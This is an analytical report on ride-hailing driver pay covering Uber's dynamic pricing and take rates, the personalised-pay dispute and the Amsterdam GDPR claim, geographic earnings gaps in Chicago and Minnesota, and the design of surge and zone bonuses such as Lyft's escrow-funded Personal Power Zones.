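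The break is odd because a model trained on 2019 trips did well in 2024. Part of the cause may be that, for about a year from February 2022, one field in Uber's files stopped recording the passenger's fare, so a model that relied on that field would have learned a false pattern. Still, no driver has 1.5 million trips to study, and the researchers treat their model as an upper limit on what an experienced driver could work out. Pay that a computer can predict may therefore seem random to drivers.

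### How far to trust a volunteer sample

The 258 drivers were a small share of the roughly 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK, and they had signed up with an organisation that campaigns against Uber's pay practices. Drivers with a grievance were probably more likely to join. The sample was also young, with about 58% under 40, compared with 32% of London's private-hire drivers, though an earlier study co-written by an Uber employee put the share among Uber drivers at 52%.

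Average hourly pay among volunteers could easily differ from the average for all drivers. The variable split of fares is harder to attribute to who volunteered, because the same records showed a fixed commission before dynamic pricing. The claimants in the court case described below say that Uber made its UK commission variable in 2022. If so, the audit's "before" year already included some variable commissions, and the audit may understate the change.

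Responding to press reports that Uber kept as much as 47% of a fare, a spokesman said that such figures were "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that the company's take rate had been stable for years. Uber's weekly figures deduct passenger discounts and outside charges, such as London's congestion fee, from its share. Binns and colleagues left both out, arguing that Uber chooses to give the discounts and that the charges only reimburse drivers for money already spent.

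### American estimates of Uber's share

In the United States, most of the trip-level evidence comes from critics of Uber, and its findings are similar. *Taking Seattle for a Ride* (2025), a drivers' union report, used drivers' tax data on more than 1.4 million trips. The report found that Uber's average take rose from $4.69 a trip in 2019 to $13.06 in 2024, when it was 35% of the fare. During surge pricing, Uber sometimes took more than half.

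Len Sherman, an adjunct professor at Columbia Business School, has made the most widely cited estimates. His 2025 study, *How Uber Became A Cash-Generating Machine*, links upfront pricing to higher profits for Uber and lower earnings for drivers, according to Columbia Business School's *Uber's Algorithm and Driver Pay* (2025). In a Medium article that drew on commercial data, Sherman estimated that Uber drivers' average monthly income fell by 17% in 2023 and that Uber's take rate had reached 40% by the third quarter of that year. Uber told San Francisco Public Press that his take-rate figures were "wildly and historically misleading". The fall in monthly income could also partly reflect drivers working fewer hours.

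Sherman's 2026 analysis is based on about 50,000 trips that three drivers, one each in Dallas, Miami and Tampa, completed over nine years. He found that the gap between fares and driver pay began to widen in 2019, when Uber cut its payouts, and grew sharply after upfront pricing arrived in 2022. The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup* reports that Uber kept more than half the fare on some of these rides, compared with 15% to 20% a decade ago. All three drivers had worked in the same city for at least five years, mostly on standard and mid-priced services, so a change in the type of work is unlikely to explain the widening gap. Their take-home pay barely changed from year to year while fares rose, according to Jalopnik's *Uber's Rising Rideshare Fares Aren't Helping Its Drivers With Inflation*.

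Fifty thousand trips are enough to track what happened to these three people, but they are weak evidence about new drivers, part-timers or other cities. Uber disputes the numbers and says it kept an average of 21% of each fare in the third quarter of 2025. Some of the gap between 21% and 35% is probably due to differences in what each side counts as Uber's money.

Average pay per trip rose 7.6% in dollar terms in the year to the second quarter of 2026, reaching $15.78 before costs and passing its 2021 peak for the first time, according to the data company Gridwise in *Inside the Q2 2026 Rideshare Economy* (2026). Drivers may still be no better off if they wait longer between trips.

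### From uneven trips to uneven weeks

Random differences in pay per trip mostly even out over a week, as luck in dispatch does. If each trip randomly pays about 30% more or less than is typical for its length, the weekly total typically varies by about 3% for a driver who does 80 trips and by nearly 10% for one who does ten. This variation is therefore unlikely to be the main reason a full-time driver has a bad week. Low offers would reduce weekly pay more if they came in runs, because of a slow month or something the software has inferred about the driver.

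The Oxford audit, Sherman's analyses and the TUC report do not directly measure how much a driver's income varies from week to week. Binns and his co-authors calculated hourly pay for each week, so their data could be used to measure it. Comparing the coefficient of variation of each driver's weekly earnings before and after February 2023 would show whether dynamic pricing made incomes less steady.

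The available evidence is testimony. Sharp presents accounts from 11 platform workers, both drivers and food couriers, but doesn't explain how the TUC found or chose them. Zara, who drives in the Midlands, avoids working at night for safety and so misses the best-paid hours. She makes only £60 to £80 on some days, and she cannot plan because her pay goes "up and down" every month. Khurram, in London, began on a fixed 25% commission and now works 12 hours a day instead of 10. He was offered £90 for a 240-mile return trip between Heathrow and Birmingham. Vladimir, who accepts only about 18% of the jobs he is sent, took out loans because he believed his income was steady, but it then declined.

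These accounts show how variable pay can harm people, who mostly respond by working longer. The accounts cannot show how common the harm is, and several of the complaints are more about low pay than unsteady pay.

PowerSwitch Action and Gig Workers Rising, two groups that campaign for workers, ran a larger American survey of 2,552 Uber drivers recruited through Facebook advertisements. More than half said that, in the previous month, they had earned less in a day than they expected while using the app several times a week. Uber objected that the sample was unrepresentative and gave too little weight to part-timers, who it says make up most of its drivers. There is also no earlier survey to compare it with, and drivers had disappointing days under the old rates too.

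### The dispute over personalised pay

The sharpest disagreement is about whether Uber adjusts pay to the individual driver. Veena Dubal, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, calls the practice "algorithmic wage discrimination". In this argument, the platform uses every offer to test how little a driver will work for, recording whether she accepts and lowering later offers accordingly.

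A made-up example shows the incentive. A passenger will pay £15, and the platform can offer either of two drivers £8 or £10. The platform's expected margin is the fare minus the driver's pay, multiplied by the chance that the driver accepts.

| | Chance of accepting £8 | Expected margin | Chance of accepting £10 | Expected margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 90% | £6.30 | 95% | £4.75 |
| Beth | 30% | £2.10 | 90% | £4.50 |

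A platform that knew these odds would offer Amir £8 and Beth £10 for the same trip, because Amir has been less choosy.

Drivers believe something like this happens. Claude, a courier for Deliveroo and Uber Eats, told Sharp that a worker who keeps accepting £3 will keep being offered £3. American drivers have laid their phones side by side and watched Uber, and also Lyft, offer them different sums for the same ride. Critics also quote Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, who told investors in February 2024 that the company's focus was "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver".

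Uber denies that it personalises fares or penalises drivers for turning trips down. Khosrowshahi's remark is inconclusive because he also spoke of targeting trips to drivers according to their preferences and behaviour, which could mean sending airport runs to drivers who like them, for the same pay any other driver would get.

Low pay also has a simpler possible explanation. Sherman, quoted in San Francisco Public Press, argues that Uber need pay only the minimum that *any* driver will accept for a trip. A platform can find that minimum without knowing anything about individual drivers, by starting low and raising the offer until someone accepts. If several idle drivers near Beth would accept £8, Uber has no reason to offer her £10, whatever it knows about her. When many drivers are waiting, personal data adds little to the platform's power to pay less.

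### The claim in Amsterdam

On 2 September 2026, WIE International, a Dutch foundation linked to Worker Info Exchange, filed a collective action against Uber at the Amsterdam District Court. It covers anyone who has completed at least one Uber trip since December 2020 in the UK, the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany, France, Poland or Romania. The court's summary of the summons, WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, sets out three complaints:

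- Uber's software decides what drivers earn and which trips they get with no human involvement. The foundation argues that this breaches Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people.
- Uber trained its algorithms on drivers' personal data with no valid legal basis and without telling them enough about it.
- Uber sent drivers' data to the United States between August 2021 and November 2023 without the required safeguards.

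The foundation wants Uber to stop the first two practices, destroy the data involved and compensate drivers. In the summary, it alleges intrusive profiling but not that Uber pays each driver the least she will accept. Even if a court found the system unlawful because no human takes part in its decisions, Dubal's question would remain open.

The foundation hired the economics consultancy Oxera to estimate the lost income, using trip data obtained through drivers' access requests. In Oxera's preliminary report, 66.7% of drivers in the British data had lost income, by an average of £5,337 a year, and 48% of those in the Dutch data had lost an average of €7,508. Adjusted for inflation, the losses came to £3.44 and €7.15 an hour, according to *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (Richardson, 2026).

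These averages cover only the drivers who lost. Averaged over all drivers in the data, the annual losses would be at most about £3,560 and €3,600, and lower if other drivers gained. The loss figures also depend on Oxera's estimate of what drivers would have earned without dynamic pay, the baseline WIE International's *Participation Agreement* uses to define the loss. Innsworth Capital is backing the claimants financially and could receive up to 25% of drivers' compensation if the claimants win.

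Noovo Info's *Uber visé par une action collective de chauffeurs à échelle européenne* (2026) reports that Uber, which had not yet seen the filing, "categorically" rejected the allegations in a statement to Agence France-Presse. The spokesperson said that drivers are free to refuse any trip and see the destination and pay beforehand, and that Uber's percentage has remained stable. These points don't directly answer the Article 22 complaint, which is about how Uber makes the offer.

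### Evidence that would separate personal pay from ordinary variation

Records of completed trips cannot show whether Uber personalises pay offers, because they leave out the offers that drivers refused. If Uber made every driver the same mix of offers, spread evenly between 80p and £1.60 a minute, a driver who accepted everything would average £1.20 a minute, while one who refused anything below £1.20 would average £1.40. Their recorded pay would differ by 17% without any personalisation.

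Comparing the phones on the table is a better test, since the offers are for one request at one place and time. But a single difference could come from a bonus, a random price trial or an offer that changed between one phone and the next, so the test needs many drivers and many repetitions. Consumer Reports ran a test like this for passengers in 2026, when 174 volunteers checked more than 40 Uber and Lyft routes at nearly the same moment. Every route had several prices, and on the 30 routes it tested online, the median gap between the highest and lowest price groups was 42.4%. A similar test for drivers should check whether the same people keep getting the low offers.

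Even a persistent gap would not show what caused it. To find the cause, researchers could randomly assign half of a group of drivers to refuse every offer below a set rate for a month while the others carried on as before, then have the two groups compare offers for the same requests. If the drivers who had refused low offers were now being offered more, their refusals must have raised their pay.

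The table test would miss personalisation in which every driver is offered the same price for a given trip but the software sends the worst trips to the drivers most likely to accept them. Detecting this requires a full log of offers, including refused ones, for drivers working in the same area at the same hours.

Uber holds those logs, and drivers already have some legal claim to an explanation. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber made automated decisions when it assigned rides and calculated prices, and that drivers were entitled to know the logic behind them, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands Uber Ola found to violate drivers rights*. The court also did not accept trade secrecy as a reason to withhold this information, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The most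 useful disclosure would be the list of inputs to the pay model. If the list includes a driver's past acceptances, and changing only those changes the offer for an identical trip, Uber is personalising pay.

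## What driving in outlying and low-income areas pays

A trip to the edge of the city can pay twice as much as a short trip in the centre and still leave the driver worse off. Suppose central trips pay $12 each and take 20 minutes, including the wait and the drive to the passenger. A longer trip to the outskirts pays $24, but the driver then returns to the centre without a passenger.

| | Two central trips | One trip to the edge |
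|---|---|---|
| Driver's pay | $24 | $24 |
| Waiting and driving to pickups | 16 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Carrying passengers | 24 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Driving back empty | none | 25 minutes |
| Total time | 40 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Pay per hour with a passenger | $60.00 | $57.60 |
| Pay per hour overall | $36.00 | $24.00 |

An hour in the centre brings in $36, so the edge trip would have to pay $12 more to match that, before the cost of extra mileage. If the edge trip involves ten more miles than an hour of central work, it costs the driver another $3 at the 30 cents a mile that Hall and colleagues used, or $6.38 at the 63.8 cents that Parrott and Reich calculated for Minnesota in *Transportation Network Company Driver Earnings Analysis and Pay Standard Options* (2024).

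The two jobs pay almost the same per hour with a passenger. Any loss on the edge trip comes after the drop-off. If the driver finds a $24 fare back to the centre, she earns at least as much as she would have there, as long as waiting for the new passenger and reaching the pickup take no more than 20 minutes in total. If they take only ten, she makes $41 an hour, which is more than she would have made in the centre. Zone bonuses and New York City's higher rates for trips that leave the city both partly compensate drivers for the risk of not finding such a fare.

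### What Chicago passengers pay in each area

Chicago publishes the times, locations and prices of trips that ride-hailing companies report to it. Dang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Disparities in Rideshare Drivers' Earning and Work Patterns*, used the records from 2018 to 2023 to compare regions of the city. They divided what passengers paid, including tips and additional charges, by the hours drivers spent carrying them. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for trips that started in the region and the second is for trips that ended there.

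| Region | 2019, per driving hour | 2023, per driving hour |
|---|---|---|
| Airport | $66.21 / $65.97 | $97.17 / $87.52 |
| Central | $59.76 / $61.44 | $94.88 / $98.42 |
| Southwest Side | about $58 | about $75 |
| Northwest Side | $56.00 / $54.13 | |
| Far Southwest Side | | $72.97 / $70.37 |

Dang and colleagues report that the centre's lead over the lowest region grew from 7–13% in 2019 to 30–40% in 2023. The lowest region was the Northwest Side in 2019 and the Far Southwest Side in 2023, and their text gives no 2019 figure for the far south, so these figures don't track one place over time. The Southwest Side has figures for both years, and the centre's lead over it grew from about 3% to about 27%, which supports the claim that the gap widened.

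Some of the captions don't match the text. One gives about $30 an hour for the Far Southeast and Far Southwest Sides in 2023, less than half the amount in the text. It also lists the Southwest Side among the top-earning areas, although its $75 is much closer to the bottom of the range. The text's numbers are probably right, because the 30–40% gap follows from them.

Chicago's prices did not compensate drivers for an empty drive back. In 2023, passengers travelling to the Far Southwest Side paid slightly less per hour of driving than those leaving it, and 28% less than those travelling to the centre. Over the year, however, about as many trips left the area as entered it, with 1.98% of the city's pickups and 1.91% of its drop-offs. At 200,000 to 300,000 trips a day citywide, that is roughly 4,000 to 6,000 pickups a day. Drivers who end up there therefore have trips to serve, but the difficulty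 is finding one that is nearby at that moment and goes back towards the centre.

### From fares to pay

Drivers receive less than passengers pay. Uber's average take rate worldwide was 29.3% in the second quarter of 2023, according to Dang and colleagues, and passengers also pay charges on top of the fare. The Oxford audit found that in Britain, Uber kept a larger share of the fare on trips where passengers paid more per minute. If it does the same in Chicago, drivers' pay varies less across the city than fares do. Any tax that applied only to downtown trips would also make the gap in what passengers pay larger than the gap in what drivers earn.

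Even the citywide level of drivers' pay is in dispute. The average Uber driver in Chicago grosses $29.35 an hour and keeps $23.01, according to HR&Advisors' *Uber Rideshare Drivers Net Earnings Study* (2025). The consultancy combined public figures with proprietary data from Uber, according to its *Uber Rideshare Driver Earnings and Benchmarking Study* (2025). An earlier study for the city by the accounting firm Crowe, based on trips from 2018 to 2020, found that nearly all full-time drivers kept at least $20 an hour. Crowe counted only the time and miles driven with a passenger in the car. Parrott and Reich adjusted its results to include the rest of drivers' time in the app, and concluded that most full-time drivers kept less than $5.50 an hour.

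Much of the difference between $23.01 and $5.50 comes from different estimates of the cost of the car. HR&A's $6.34 an hour in expenses would cover only 11 miles at the 58 cents a mile that Crowe used. The same uncertainty affects any comparison between areas, because drivers who work the outskirts drive more miles without a passenger.

### Chicago's simulated drivers

To protect privacy, Chicago's records don't identify drivers, so researchers can't follow one person through a day. Dang and colleagues built simulated drivers instead:

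1. The software picks a trip at random.
2. It looks for trips that start within 15 minutes of the first one's end and within a mile of its drop-off point.
3. It picks one of these at random and assigns it to the same driver.
4. It repeats this until no suitable trip remains or the driver reaches eight hours or 25 trips.

The researchers ran this on one August week in 2019 and one in 2023. They kept the simulated drivers with more than two trips a day, about 164,000 in the first week and 115,000 in the second. A clustering algorithm then grouped these drivers by similarity in earnings, location and hours, producing nine groups for 2019 and eleven for 2023. The table shows four of the 2023 groups. The last column shows the results with a 15-minute wait added to every trip.

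| Group in 2023 | Payment per trip | Payment per driving hour | Payment per estimated hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest group, about 21 trips a day | $17.08 | $62.59 | $33.44 |
| Northwest Side, over 40% of trips | $15.68 | $58.39 | $31.00 |
| Far Southeast and South Sides, about half of trips | $12.74 | $52.47 | $26.76 |
| Airport-focused | $21.28 | $96.66 | $46.40 |

The first three groups spread their trips across the day, so late-night fares don't explain much of the difference between them. The southern group brought in 20% less per estimated hour than the largest group, and the Northwest Side group brought in 7% less. Across all groups, the estimated hourly figure ranged from $23.75 to $29.77 in 2019 and from $26.76 to $46.40 in 2023.

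Dang and colleagues' table lists $12.74 as the southern group's payment per trip, but they write that the group earned as little as $12.74 an hour. The arithmetic supports the table. At $52.47 per driving hour, a $12.74 trip lasts about 15 minutes, and including the 15-minute wait brings the pay to roughly $26 an hour. Dang and colleagues also write that one 2019 group earned $60.53 an hour, a number that does not appear in the table.

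The assumption of equal waits matters more than these slips. The method assigns every driver a 15-minute wait, but waits are probably longer in quiet areas. Fifteen minutes is also the longest gap that the linking rule allows between two trips, so it is too long for busy drivers. If the eight-hour limit includes the gaps between trips, the largest group can't have averaged more than about seven minutes per gap, and its payments come to about $45 an hour instead of $33. If the southern drivers do wait 15 minutes, their hourly payments are then 40% lower than the largest group's.

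The bias is in the opposite direction at the airport, where drivers often wait a long time, as Dang and colleagues point out. Still, the airport group would have to wait about 35 minutes for each trip before its hourly figure fell to the southern group's.

The linking rule also leaves out the cost of the empty drive back in the worked example. The simulation can't include a driver who takes a passenger to the edge and returns empty for 25 minutes, because her next trip starts too late and too far away to be linked to the last one. The software instead ends her day at the drop-off and gives the next trip to another driver.

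The southern group had no counterpart in 2019, and Dang and colleagues suggest that drivers now specialise in low-paying districts or that the platforms steer them there. A simpler explanation is that the south's share of trips grew. When more trips are close together, the software can more easily combine them into a driver's day, even if no real driver changed her habits. The algorithm also sorted drivers partly by earnings, which itself creates some of the difference in earnings between groups.

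The regional comparison is the stronger half of the study because it rests on actual prices. It shows that an hour with a passenger brings in less in the far south than in the centre. Chicago's public data can't show how much longer drivers in the far south go without a passenger.

### Pay records from Minnesota

Parrott and Reich had records that are missing for Chicago. Minnesota's labour department commissioned their study, and Uber and Lyft gave the state data on about 18 million trips in 2022, including drivers' pay, waiting times and an anonymous code for each driver. Parrott and Reich limited their earnings analysis to drivers who averaged at least ten hours a week, and compared the seven counties around Minneapolis and St. Paul (the Twin Cities) with the rest of the state, which had 5% of the trips.

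| Average for 2022 | Twin Cities area | Rest of Minnesota | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour with a passenger | $52.94 | $46.42 | −12% |
| Share of app time with a passenger | 57.7% | 45.9% | −20% |
| Pay per hour in the app | $30.27 | $22.03 | −27% |
| Pay per hour after vehicle costs | $14.48 | $9.28 | −36% |

Driving in outlying and low-income areas pays 12% less per passenger hour than driving elsewhere. Counting time spent waiting and driving to pickups more than doubles the gap, and subtracting vehicle costs widens it further. Lower utilisation accounts for nearly two-thirds of the difference in hourly pay.

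Drivers outside the Twin Cities had a passenger for less of each hour, mainly because their trips were short. The average passenger there rode for about 10 minutes and 4.5 miles, compared with 15 minutes and 7.9 miles in the Twin Cities. Unpaid time per trip differed less, at about 12 minutes outside the metro area and 11 minutes in it. If unpaid time per trip had been the same in both areas, drivers outside the metro area would still have had a passenger for just 49% of the hour. Shorter trips therefore account for about 8 points of the 12-point gap in utilisation, and longer waits and pickups account for the rest. A small-town driver with steady work can still earn little, because each ten-minute fare also has to cover about 12 minutes of waiting and driving to the pickup.

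Tips added 16.4% to drivers' pay outside the Twin Cities area and 10.7% within it, which reduces the 27% pay gap to about 23%.

These records understate waiting times. For each trip, the companies counted the wait only from the last offer the driver turned down, and they left out any wait that did not lead to a trip. If a driver waits 40 minutes in a small town and then goes home without a trip, none of that time is recorded. This probably happens more in quiet places, so the true gap is likely to be larger. Drivers were also in short supply in 2022. About 40% of trips had no recorded wait because drivers had accepted them during the previous ride, and waits have probably lengthened as more drivers have joined.

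Lyft rejected the findings, calling the study "dishonest" and much of the report "nonsensical" in the Star Tribune's *Minnesota Uber and Lyft drivers often earn less than minimum wage*. The most debatable assumption is the cost of the car, which Parrott and Reich set at the federal tax mileage rate of about 60 cents a mile. At 30 cents, drivers in both areas would keep several dollars more an hour, but those outside the Twin Cities would still keep about 30% less than those in the Twin Cities. The pay gap before costs is based on the companies' own figures.

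The records gave locations only by county, so Parrott and Reich could compare the metro area with small cities and rural counties but could not distinguish poor neighbourhoods in Minneapolis from rich ones. The Minnesota evidence therefore covers low-demand areas but is weak for low-income districts of a big city, where trips may be plentiful.

### Low demand

A lack of requests can explain most of the pattern in the Minnesota records, where drivers wait longer for a trip and rarely see surge pricing. Fewer requests could also explain lower prices on Chicago's far south side, if surge is less frequent there than downtown.

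But drivers can leave, which should limit how far low demand pushes down their pay. If two of the four drivers in a quiet suburb go elsewhere, the remaining two get twice as many trips each. Drivers should keep leaving until those who stay earn about as much as they could in the centre, after allowing for the drive. If a pay gap persists, something must be keeping drivers there or bringing new ones in. Some drivers arrive on trips from the centre without having chosen the area, and others have their own reasons to work there.

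### Drivers' choices

The best evidence on where drivers choose to work comes from *The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy* (Cook, Diamond and colleagues, 2021), which used Uber's records of more than a million American drivers. It found that women earned roughly 7% less than men, although Uber paid both by the same formula. Experience with the app, driving speed and where drivers worked accounted for the whole gap. Where they worked depended mostly on where they lived and, to a lesser extent, on safety.

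This shows that location affects pay enough to produce lasting differences between groups of drivers, even if the software treats them the same. The 7% also reflects speed and experience, so it does not measure how much less a quiet area pays.

The pay a driver gives up by working in an outlying district depends partly on where she lives, because every shift starts and ends at home. A driver who lives in the district might earn $28 an hour there or $33 downtown. If driving downtown and back adds an unpaid hour to a six-hour shift, she makes $198 in seven hours, which is also about $28 an hour, and she pays for more fuel, so she loses nothing by working near home. A driver who lives downtown and ends up in the same district after a drop-off loses the full $5 an hour while working there.

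Drivers also turn down trips. In the Minnesota study's survey, which 1,827 drivers answered, 23% said they turned down at least a fifth of offers, and another 28% turned down between 5% and 20%. As a reason, 83% cited trips that paid too little or would take them somewhere it would be hard to get another. The study reports these two reasons together, so it is unclear how many drivers avoid certain destinations even when the fare is good. Casual drivers were underrepresented among respondents.

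Drivers' refusals explain poor service better than they explain low pay. When some drivers avoid a district, those who work there face less competition, so passengers should wait longer and drivers should wait less. Drivers waited about 4.6 minutes per trip outside the Twin Cities metro area, compared with 3.2 inside it, which fits low demand better than avoidance. Avoidance may matter more in low-income parts of big cities. Dang and colleagues cite research that found longer waits and more frequent cancellations for Black passengers. These harm riders but may not show up in drivers' earnings.

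### Platform steering

The platform could also cause the gap by sending drivers in some areas worse trips or setting lower pay there. Dang and colleagues raise the possibility that matching favours drivers in busy areas. They couldn't test this because they had no data on which drivers received which offers, and they assigned trips to their simulated drivers at random.

Lyft's dispatch score could help or hurt drivers in quiet areas, since it favours those who wait there but marks down trips that end there. Pricing is a more plausible explanation, because upfront pricing lets Uber set fares and pay by location. In Chicago, Dang and colleagues found a substantial gap between the far south and the centre in 2022 and 2023, which roughly fits the arrival of upfront pricing in mid-2022. However, fares had started to climb across the city in early 2021, well before that change, and the pandemic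 changed where and when people travelled. Lower fares in the far south also don't fit well with a company charging whatever each area will bear, since riders with few other ways to travel are the least put off by high prices, according to Hall's review.

Better data could separate the three explanations. Comparing the same driver's earnings in a quiet area and a busy one, at the same hour of the week, would remove differences in skill and experience. If her pay still dropped in the quiet area, the cause would be the place or the platform. To tell those two apart, researchers could study requests that were equally close to two free drivers, one on each side of a district boundary. They could check whether the offer regularly went to the driver on the busier side and whether the pay depended on which side the passenger was on.

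Minnesota's records allow a rough version of the first comparison because they include a code for each driver and a county for each trip. The second comparison requires data on the offers that drivers refused or never received, which the companies did not give to the state.

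## Bonuses that draw drivers to a zone

A platform can pay drivers extra to go where too few choose to work. The surge map is the oldest way of doing this. When requests in a neighbourhood exceed the number of free drivers, the driver's app colours the area, from light orange for a small increase in pay to dark red for a large one. According to Uber's *How surge pricing works*, the trip offer shows the increase as a multiplier, an added amount or part of a single upfront sum, depending on the city.

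### Why experienced drivers don't chase surge

A driver who follows the surge map spends fuel and time before she knows what she will earn. In 2017 the data company Gridwise published a guide telling drivers never to chase surges. In *Driver Positioning and Incentive Budgeting with an Escrow Mechanism for Ridesharing Platforms*, Ong, Freund and Crapis (2021) describe a Lyft bonus system they built and explain why the advice makes sense.

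Surge prices change too fast for drivers to follow. Uber updates its prices every two minutes, so a driver twelve minutes from a red zone arrives after about six updates. Ong and colleagues plotted surge levels at three busy spots in the San Francisco Bay Area, all within a mile of each other, and found that they fluctuated in ways even Lyft couldn't predict.

Drivers also can't see who else is on the way. The colour on the map roughly reflects how short of drivers an area is relative to its requests, so it doesn't show how many more drivers are needed. Suppose one district has 4 requests and 2 free drivers, while another has 40 requests and 20 free drivers. Both might show the same surge. If ten more drivers go to each, eight of them find no passenger in the first district, while the second is still ten drivers short.

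Finally, the trip may start outside the zone that drew the driver. Under Lyft's old scheme, Prime Time, the driver's bonus depended on the passenger's location, so a driver waiting in a high-surge area could get a request from a nearby street with little or no surge. The high price made this more likely because it deterred the passengers closest to her. She then had a longer pickup and a smaller bonus.

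### Evidence that maps move drivers

Drivers respond to the surge map. In *Surge Pricing Moves Uber's Driver-Partners*, Lu, Frazier and Kislev (2018) studied an outage that hid the map from some Uber drivers in 10 major cities, and compared the change in these drivers' behaviour with the change among drivers who could still see it. Seeing the map explained 10% to 60% of drivers' decisions about where to position themselves and raised their revenue on surged trips by up to 70%.

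The 70% is the top of a range and covers only surged trips, so it is weak evidence about a whole week's income. Drivers who could see the map were also competing for passengers with drivers who couldn't, so some of their gain may have come at the other drivers' expense. Lyft has measured how much this kind of competition can inflate an estimate. In a test of one of its positioning bonuses, comparing drivers who got the offer with drivers who didn't suggested that the bonus raised bookings by 39.7%, while comparing days with the bonus to days without it suggested a gain of 1.6%.

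The outage is good evidence that drivers act on what the map shows, but much weaker evidence that they would all earn more if they all did so.

### A multiplier or a fixed amount

Surge originally multiplied the fare. Around 2019 Uber began replacing the multiplier with a fixed amount added to each trip, with some adjustment for very long trips. *Driver Surge Pricing* (Garg and Nazerzadeh, 2019), whose second author worked at Uber, sets out the theory behind the change.

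In their model, the market switches at random between surge and normal states. The driver knows how long each trip will take and can refuse it without penalty. Her pay depends on the state when the trip begins, even if surge ends halfway through. If the market never changed, a flat rate per minute would make every trip worth accepting, since refusing one only means more unpaid waiting. When surge comes and goes, a driver whose pay is multiplied during surge can earn more by refusing short trips during surge and long trips outside it.

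In a made-up example, trips last 10 or 30 minutes with equal probability and normally pay 80 cents a minute. Surge pricing could either double this rate or add $16 to every trip, and both options cost the platform the same on average. During a surge, a driver gets a request for a 10-minute trip. If she refuses, the next request will come five minutes later, with a one-in-five chance that the surge will have ended by then. The surge will be over by the end of any trip she takes, and she earns 50 cents a minute from ordinary work, including waiting time.

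| | Surge doubles the fare | Surge adds $16 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for a 10-minute trip | $16.00 | $24.00 |
| Pay for a 30-minute trip | $48.00 | $40.00 |
| Average earnings over 35 minutes if she takes the 10-minute trip | $28.50 | $36.50 |
| Average earnings over 35 minutes if she refuses it | $33.10 | $33.10 |

With the multiplier she should hold out for a long trip, and with the fixed amount she should take the short one.

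The payment that makes drivers willing to accept every surge trip in the model is

pay = m × length + z × q(length)

where m is a rate per minute, z is a dollar amount and q is the chance that the area will no longer be surging when the trip ends. If surges last 15 minutes on average and come an hour apart, q is 45% for a 10-minute trip, 73% for a 30-minute trip and 79% for an hour. Since q climbs quickly and then levels off, the formula comes close to a rate per minute plus a fixed amount.

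Even with a fixed surge bonus, drivers can have reason to refuse trips outside surge. A long trip to the outskirts at normal pay on a quiet afternoon can tie a driver up just as surge begins. Garg and Nazerzadeh prove that if surge pays enough more than ordinary work, no payment rule for normal trips can make them all worth taking. A surge multiplier can be better than a fixed bonus if surge lasts for hours, as it might on the day of a big event, because the driver doesn't have to worry that surge will end after one short trip.

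To check the theory, Garg and Nazerzadeh used about 503,000 trips that RideAustin drivers completed in early 2017. They paired each driver who took a trip with another free driver nearby and compared what the two earned over the next 90 minutes. Under RideAustin's multiplier, only long trips became more valuable as surge rose, and drivers would often have earned more by refusing short ones. They then recalculated everyone's pay with a fixed amount in place of the multiplier, keeping total spending at each surge level the same. This raised the value of short trips at high surge by about $15 an hour and made drivers' hourly earnings over a shift steadier. The recalculation assumes that drivers would have behaved the same under either scheme.

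Drivers who get long trips lose money when a platform switches from percentage bonuses to flat ones. KQED interviewed a Lyft driver named Swiger after the company made this switch. On a $30 ride from Oakland to San Francisco, a 40% bonus would have paid her $12, while the flat bonus sometimes topped out at $4. A flat $4 would pay her more than the 40% bonus only on fares under $10. A flat bonus also covers less of the empty drive back after a long trip to the edge of the city. Garg and Nazerzadeh's calculation kept drivers' total pay the same and changed only how it was distributed, but a platform that switches doesn't have to keep total pay the same.

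### How Lyft's Personal Power Zones worked

Lyft replaced Prime Time for drivers with Personal Power Zones, and by 2021 it had rolled them out to all 320 cities where it operated. A driver saw a marked area with a fixed bonus, qualified by driving there, and received the money after completing the next ride. Passengers still paid surge prices, which funded the bonuses.

The difficulty was timing. To bring drivers to a busy place, Lyft had to promise them money before the passengers there had paid it. Its solution was a set of virtual accounts, one for each small area of the city, which Ong and colleagues call an escrow mechanism. The software repeated these steps:

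1. When a driver accepts a surge-priced request, Lyft credits the surge part of the quoted fare to the account for the pickup area. It corrects the balance later if the passenger cancels or changes the trip.
2. The software estimates how many requests and idle drivers each area will have, and how likely a driver in one area is to move to another if Lyft offers her a bonus.
3. A first optimisation decides what share of the idle drivers in each area should get an offer, and where to send them. It aims for the highest expected fares, leaving surge out so that the software has no reason to prefer a badly balanced market. It also keeps some drivers in reserve so that pickups stay short, and it must have enough money for at least the minimum bonus.
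4. A second optimisation sets the amounts. Each bonus is roughly the available balance divided by the number of drivers likely to come, and every driver sent to the same place gets the same offer. Accounts in nearby areas can contribute, because a driver who reaches one area may pick up a passenger in the next.
5. The offers appear on drivers' phones. When a driver earns one, Lyft charges it to the accounts that funded it.

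Suppose three passengers in one area pay surge charges of $5, $8 and $11, which puts $24 in the account. If the software offers a bonus to eight drivers and expects half to come, it can offer $6 each. If six come and all get rides, the bonuses cost $36 and Lyft has overspent by $12.

An earlier version overspent by far more. It based bonuses on how much one extra driver would add in each area, which works only if one driver moves. With ten requests and eight drivers, a ninth driver adds a whole ride, but a twelfth adds almost nothing. The software paid as if each arrival were worth as much as the first, and it sometimes spent up to 15 times its budget. The overspending became so bad that Lyft withdrew the product from a major city.

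### What Lyft reported

Lyft itself reported the results of the later version. It assigned half its drivers to the new bonuses and half to the old surge map, then used a statistical model to correct for competition between the two groups.

| Measure | Change with Personal Power Zones |
|---|---|
| Bookings | slightly over +0.5% |
| Hours driven | +0.53% (+1.43% at peak times) |
| Pickup times | −1.1% |
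| Cancellations by drivers | −12.5% |
| Drivers' earnings in aggregate | no change |
| Median hourly earnings | +$0.20 (up to +$0.50 in some weeks) |

Lyft expected the total to stay flat, since the scheme only redistributed surge money among drivers. A gain of 20 cents an hour comes to $8 over a 40-hour week. If "constant in aggregate" refers to total earnings, drivers worked about half a per cent more hours for the same money, so average hourly pay fell slightly although the median rose.

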